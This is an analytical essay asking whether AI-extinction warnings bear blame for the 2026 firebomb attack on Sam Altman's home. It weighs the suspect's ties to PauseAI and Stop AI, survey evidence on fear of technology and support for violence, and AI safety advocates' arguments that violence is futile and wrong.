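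Writing about extinction clearly had some influence on him. But belief in the danger doesn't explain why he chose violence, since the people he credited don't recommend it. In January, when the interviewer asked whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary, he answered "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said that one person would not make much of a dent. He said he did not agree with what Mangione had done but found it interesting that many people excused it. By his own account, he was thinking about the public's reaction to an earlier killing that had nothing to do with AI.

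His mental state is also in dispute. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and had earlier told a court that he is autistic. Longview's interviewer, who spoke to him remotely about ten weeks before the attack, thought him "earnest" and "cogent". If he was psychotic, he may have been heading for a crisis anyway, and the extinction arguments may have supplied its subject. If he was well and acting on a considered view, "unstable people" doesn't describe him, and advocates would need to worry about the effect of their arguments on healthy people too. Police have also considered whether he had help. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for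 a late checkout.

People also dispute how closely he was tied to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI. Critics of the group point to his membership of its Discord server. PauseAI says that he had no role in the organisation, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). He had joined the server about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages, or about one every three weeks, which is a weak connection. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". The connection with Stop AI deserves more attention. Longview's reporters found that he had asked on that group's server whether talk of violence would get him banned, and the man behind the November threat had once belonged to Stop AI. Two cases prove little, but they give anyone who runs such a forum good reason to watch for others.

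A second incident took place near Altman's house soon afterwards. OpenAI called it unrelated, so it should not count as further evidence for the charge.

Moreno-Gama denies the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, as Newsday (2026) reported in May. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists the separate federal charges, one of which carries five to 20 years in prison. The U.S. attorney promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

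If a court finds that he did it, and everyone agrees that he would have stayed in Texas if he had never heard of Yudkowsky, then the causal charge is correct in his case. The warning that AI is about to kill everyone could still be true. The charge is therefore a reasonable argument about how people should speak. It supports, for example, avoiding treating individual executives as murderers and saying clearly that violence is wrong. It becomes guilt by association when a critic uses the attack to argue that the warnings are false.

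Critics should also apply the rule to everyone. If people who warn of extinction share the blame for the Altman attack, then people who denounce health insurers share the blame for Thompson's death, and opponents of data centres share the blame for the shots in Indianapolis. Altman himself would share the blame for the attack on him, because in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

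### What surveys add

Surveys can test the charge on far more than four people. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* that reported a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. "Robust" normally means that a result survives changes in the analysis, not that the effect is large.

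A correlation like this can't show that fear makes people support violence. People who already distrust every institution may be more likely both to fear technology and to excuse attacks. Age and loneliness could have a similar effect. *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S*, a Gallup report by Maese and Ritter, found that 16% of Americans think it is sometimes OK to use violence for a political goal. Age was the strongest predictor of this view, which was most common among adults under 30 and was also associated with feeling socially isolated. If young and isolated people are also more afraid of technology, fear and support for violence would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

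"Fear of technology" also covers much more than extinction. In a YouGov survey, 83% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy and 84% about misinformation, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as worried about extinction as everyone else, at 43%. Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt therefore can't learn from a study of technological fear in general whether fear of extinction does the harm.

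In the same survey, 14% of Americans were very concerned about extinction, which would be more than 35 million adults. Almost none of them have attacked anybody, so belief in the danger does not usually lead to violence. The causal charge could still be true if the belief led even a handful of people to violence. Support for violence in a survey is also a poor guide to who will commit it.

### Destroying technology and regulating it

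Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of anti-technology extremism, offers a better way to sort these people than the line from fastest to slowest. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) is about a series of sabotage and terrorist attacks across Europe and North America, including an insurrectionary anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. Lubrano has traced hostility to technology through anarchist, eco-extremist and eco-fascist movements. GNET explains that these movements have different reasons for their hostility, but all regard technology as one "mega-machine" that people must dismantle completely. They therefore accept claims 2 and 3, and their violent members also accept claim 4. GNET calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism.

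An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the distinction to separate these movements from PauseAI and Stop AI, which it describes as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism". It puts Anti-Tech Revolution, a group that shares its name with Kaczynski's book, somewhere between the two sides, because the group accepts claims 2 and 3 but not claim 4: it wants to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means.

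ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, describes extremists who believe that an apocalypse will sweep away the existing order and bring in a new one. A critic might answer that doomers also expect an apocalypse, but they fear extinction, with nothing to come afterwards, and are trying to prevent it.

The Altman suspect fits Lubrano's distinction badly. In the parts of his document that Villalobos describes, he targets AI and the people who build and fund it, not industry as a whole. He seems to have accepted claim 4 to stop a single technology, without needing claims 2 or 3. GNET allows for this by counting people who would violently destroy one type of technology, such as AI, among the extremists. AI safety advocates can fairly say that they don't want what Kaczynski wanted, but someone who agrees with them could still be violent.

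It would still be a mistake to treat the whole movement as suspect. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, warns against "over-securitising" legitimate concerns, which means treating ordinary political complaints as matters for the security services. According to Tech Policy Press, American law enforcement has already begun to monitor local opposition. People who want to stop a data centre or pass a law can still go to a council meeting or join a campaign, and the police would gain little by making them afraid to do so.

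## Why AI safety advocates disavow Kaczynski

Leading AI safety advocates rarely mention Kaczynski. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the campaign group PauseAI have all written at length about AI and about violence, apparently without discussing him. They may see no reason to. One reader of Pessimists Archive commented that a deranged man's ravings are "negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI". But all three have explained what they want to stop and how they want to stop it, and they disagree with Kaczynski on both.

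### What they want to stop

All three accept claim 1 about superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that he expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, also says that all humans will likely die. PauseAI is more cautious, and its essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within three decades.

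AI safety advocates don't say this about technology in general. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, Yudkowsky sorts products by whom they can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different rules. He wants treaties only for products that can kill people on the other side of the planet, and he puts superintelligence in that group. He also opposes laws that let residents block new housing, a position that would be unusual for an opponent of industrial society. In the TIME article, he said that, given a free hand, he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban.

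Mowshowitz founded Balsa Research, a small policy group that wants to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that makes it expensive to ship goods between American ports. PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff are engineers who used to work in the AI industry, and they want to pause only the most capable, or "frontier", systems.

Claim 2 is that nobody can stop one technology and keep the rest. PauseAI disagrees. It calls a pause on frontier AI "entirely achievable" and rejects the name "doomer" for that reason. Yudkowsky is closer to Kaczynski because he agrees with him about competition: if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him, and if Google gave up on AI, its researchers would move to other companies. Kaczynski concluded that people have to destroy the whole system, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that all the rivals have to stop at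 once, under a rule that binds everybody.

Yudkowsky's organisation has drafted a treaty under which governments would gather the expensive specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. Governments slowed their spread for decades without a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought was the only way to keep every country from building them.

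Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, objects that enforcement would need "an all-seeing police state". Inspectors would have to check every data centre, and then ordinary computers, because people can train AI on those too. If Haldar is right, claim 2 is true after all for computing, because people could not both keep private computers and ban superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies that very few people could spend billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre, so a law against it would hardly affect anyone else. This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI costs billions. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, and the TIME article proposed lowering the legal limit over time to keep up. Nobody knows how low the limit would have to go, and if it reached home computers, Haldar would be right.

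Yudkowsky was also nearly as pessimistic as Kaczynski about the chances of reform. In 2023 he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal and wrote, "I expect that we all die." By 2026 politicians had surprised him. He had told the sponsors of a national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans from a data centre abroad, and they later added limits on exporting chips. But even at his most pessimistic he did not advocate claim 3. The last lines of the TIME article include "Shut it all down", which could be mistaken for Kaczynski's words out of context, but "it" refers to the training of large AIs.

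According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Kaczynski wanted people to use any means necessary to return to pre-industrial life. The table compares his position with those of the two sides in the argument over AI.

| | What should stop | By what means | What happens to other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | The industrial system | Any necessary, including violence | It goes too |
| AI safety advocates who want a pause or ban | Development of the most powerful AI | Laws, treaties and peaceful campaigning | People keep it and go on improving it |
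| Accelerationists | Nothing | Private investment, with little regulation | It advances as fast as possible |

Events in September 2026 made it even harder to treat a wish for slower AI as a sign of sympathy with Kaczynski. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for a slowdown that month. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards. A chart that groups everyone who wants to slow AI with the Unabomber would now have to include Altman, whose home someone had attacked five months earlier because he was building AI.

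### "The courage of your convictions"

Some critics accept that the advocates' goals differ from Kaczynski's but say that the advocates ought to behave like him anyway. These critics argue that anyone who really believed AI was about to kill everyone would use violence to stop it, so the advocates are either dangerous or insincere.

Mowshowitz collected posts of this kind after the attack on Altman. One poster called the advocates "cowards" who "believe in nothing". Another, Trey Goff, told them to have "the courage of your convictions" or be quiet. A third made the most serious version of the argument, that it is "not coherent" to say that a man will cause human extinction but that nobody may stop him by force. Mowshowitz points out that the advocates can't win, because if they support violence they are a menace, and if they oppose it critics can ignore them.

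The argument assumes that violence could prevent the extinction and that a person with enough at stake would have no other reason to hold back. The posters mostly leave out these premises, and Yudkowsky concentrates on the first. He compares belief in the danger from AI with the fear of nuclear war in 1945. People who expected every country to get the bomb and use it did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere. They worked for agreements to limit the weapons, because killing a mine owner would have made no difference.

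### Yudkowsky's case against violence

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, somebody could build a superintelligence there, and people in cities without data centres would die along with everybody else. Driving a company out of town therefore doesn't protect even the people who live there.

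Yudkowsky argues that removing one person or company would not help either. AI researchers are all working on the same problems, and if one dropped out, another would make the same discovery a few months later. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of the chips, since Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill. Blocking one coal-fired power station does leave the world a little cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

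A desperate person could answer that even a slight delay is worth having, because governments might use the extra months to agree on a treaty. Yudkowsky's response depends on his further claim that violence makes a treaty less likely. He writes that movements that give up their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and that nonviolent movements statistically succeed more often, especially in countries with working police, but he gives no figures. One reader who had reviewed the research on protests commented that violent protests probably don't work (80% confidence), but put only 40% on their backfiring. Another suspected that the historical record is biased, because violent revolutionaries who win tend to excuse or erase what they did. The evidence that violence fails is therefore better than the evidence that it actively harms a cause.

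*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post written before the attack on Altman, gives more reasons to expect violence to do harm. AI companies might classify their research, stop letting outsiders audit it, and treat employees with doubts as security threats. China, whose cooperation any treaty would need, would probably refuse to deal with a movement linked to violence. These guesses are plausible. The post also predicts that a single act of violence would probably brand the whole movement as extremist for good, which has not happened since April. Critics tried to blame the movement for the attack, but by September the heads of two leading AI companies were repeating part of its message. The attack is only a mild test of the prediction, because it hurt nobody and every major group condemned it, and a killing could have had a very different effect.

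Yudkowsky admits that the treaty he proposes relies on force, as every law does, but argues that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People who pay their taxes can expect the government not to shoot them, and an executive who obeyed a ban on superintelligence would be equally safe. People have no such assurance against attacks by individuals. Kaczynski killed a computer store owner who could not have protected himself by following any rule.

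Lawful force can still be cruel or unjust, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, and governments don't always follow their own rules. One reader cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought a king who, in the reader's view, was the one breaking the law. This is a fair objection to treating whatever a state does as legitimate, but a weak one to the treaty, because everyone would at least know in advance what they may not build.

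In the essay, Yudkowsky also addresses young people who might see the taunts. He tells them that accelerationists who dare them to be violent do so because they expect to benefit, and that the accelerationists would be frightened if they thought violence could stop AI. He probably overestimates how strategic the taunters are, since many people post insults without any plan. But his conclusion doesn't depend on their motives, and he says that only some accelerationists behave this way.

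### The airstrike sentence

Critics who say Yudkowsky already supports violence most often cite his TIME article. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky wrote that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and he wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

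The sentence is about armed forces enforcing an international ban as a last resort. Yudkowsky complains that accelerationists turned it into a call for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he did not use, and then said that the difference didn't matter. It matters here because the short version omits the treaty and governments, so a reader could take it as advice to individuals.

Other critics say Yudkowsky called for nuclear strikes on data centres. He wrote in the article that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. In a note added two days after publication, he explained that he meant the risk of the other country retaliating with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike. The misreading had some basis in his earlier remarks. Before the article appeared, he had spoken about a future treaty under which the United States and China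 would enforce a ban with nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the example and apologised for it.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quotes Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence in full. The headline is blunt but has a basis, since Yudkowsky did write that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Even when quoted accurately, the proposal is extreme. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, as Yudkowsky concedes, but he wanted the signatories to be ready to bomb a country that hadn't signed. His precedent was Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, which Israel carried out alone and without a treaty authorising it. Someone could reasonably think his plan more dangerous than AI, and he invited critics to argue that it was not worth the force it would require. That argument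 would be about war and international law, and has little to do with whether a 20-year-old should attack somebody's house.

### Strategy or morality

Most of Yudkowsky's essay explains why violence would fail, which leaves open whether he would approve of violence that worked. One poster whom Mowshowitz quotes says that Yudkowsky's only logical reason for avoiding smaller acts of violence is that they are less effective, so his views "justify violence of any kind". Yudkowsky's note to the TIME article gives this criticism a little support. In it, he wrote that unlawful force is not always wrong, and that people can make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid against American slavery in 1859.

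Mowshowitz writes that violence is ineffective and "would be immoral even if it were effective". He accepts only the force the state needs to enforce the law. He thinks advocates talk about effectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. In *Respectful dialogue*, PauseAI likewise calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" and rejects personal attacks as unethical, whether or not they would help the cause.

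Yudkowsky has a moral argument too, in his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that people are very good at persuading themselves that the greater good requires something terrible, especially when it would also bring them power, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their reasoning before acting on it. This argument counters Kaczynski's premise that disgust at a conclusion is never a reason to doubt it, which is the premise advocates should most worry about sharing with him. In 2026 Yudkowsky led with the argument that violence would be futile, because some people would not be convinced by an appeal to good character and he wanted one answer that would work for everyone.

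The critics also draw too sharp a line between strategy and morality. Most people think force against an attacker who is about to kill someone is permissible only if it is necessary and has a real chance of preventing the death. If a company would replace its chief executive within days and carry on, killing him would prevent nothing, so it would be murder and could not count as defending anyone. "It wouldn't work" is therefore a moral objection for someone tempted to see himself as a defender of humanity. Yudkowsky's illustration, that "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer", doesn't quite capture this. As one reader commented, someone who attacks Altman sees him as part of the cause, not as an unrelated puppy. That person needs to hear why removing one part would leave the danger in place.

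### What the groups said in April 2026

The organisations quickly condemned the attack on Altman. On the same day, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. PauseAI had also banned the suspect from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group does with any banned user, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them.

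Stop AI said, "We do not condone any violence whatsoever" (Common Dreams, 2026), and added that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody involved had ever been associated with the group. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that four days later the group had to give a fuller account, saying that the suspect had used its public forum but stopped posting once he learned that talk of violence would get him banned.

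A movement that secretly approved of an attack would probably still condemn it, so what the groups did before April, when disavowal was less convenient, is better evidence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled the two future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in peaceful protests, which PauseAI does not allow. Stop AI faced a harder case in November 2025. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group announced that a senior member had allegedly talked of "renouncing nonviolence" and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Members alerted the police and the AI companies. This led to national headlines linking Stop AI to a threat, which would have given members who were insincere about nonviolence every reason to keep quiet.

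### How strongly to speak

Advocates agree in rejecting violence but disagree about what language is acceptable. Mowshowitz wants them to stop calling people at AI companies "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe the words are accurate. He also wants them to stop saying that an attack was the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies, or that the companies "brought this on themselves". But he defends saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, as long as the speaker believes it. Unlike the label "mass murderer", that claim describes cause and effect and does not assign blame to a person.

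The rule is easy to apply and would protect individuals from the worst of the rhetoric, but it would not satisfy everyone who worries about radicalisation. Abrams, who wants less apocalyptic language, begins with a documentary trailer in which someone says that people who work on AI risk don't expect their children to reach high school. The remark blames nobody, so Mowshowitz would presumably allow it, but it is at least as likely as an insult to make a frightened listener desperate. Advocates who think the remark is true can't soften it much without misleading people.

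*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* gives another reason for restraint. Hostility between the camps could lead to conflict, which could make an AI catastrophe more likely, so an advocate who stirs up hatred may be adding to the danger. The post admits it is hard to judge how much any one statement contributes.

Yudkowsky asks for less than Mowshowitz does. He thinks leaders should tell their followers not to be violent and already do, and that nobody can reasonably expect this to work every time when some people are mentally ill. He won't let "any madman" decide what the public may discuss. A movement can do more than issue statements, though. A leader's essay reaches people who already read that leader, but a moderator or local organiser may notice when a member starts to change.

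Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a small, technical community warning about AI, and calls for more ordinary people to join the movement. But it also says that AI safety insiders rebuked the attack while ordinary opponents of AI celebrated it. Mowshowitz was most frightened by an Instagram comment section full of people cheering for reasons unrelated to extinction. A broader movement might be less insular, but it might also have more members who find an attack on an executive funny.

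PauseAI believes peaceful organising prevents violence. The group argues in its statement that without it there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent work more important, because it can "give people something other than violence to do". Mowshowitz believes PauseAI's condemnation is sincere, but he disliked how the group presented itself as "that peaceful path" and thinks it should take the effects of its rhetoric more seriously.

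The Altman suspect is a discouraging example for PauseAI's theory. He had found both groups' forums, but neither was enough to make him choose a protest or a letter to Congress. He never attended a PauseAI event, however, so he may have missed meeting other people, which is the part that is supposed to help. If organising has turned anyone else away from violence, there would be no arrest and probably no record of it.
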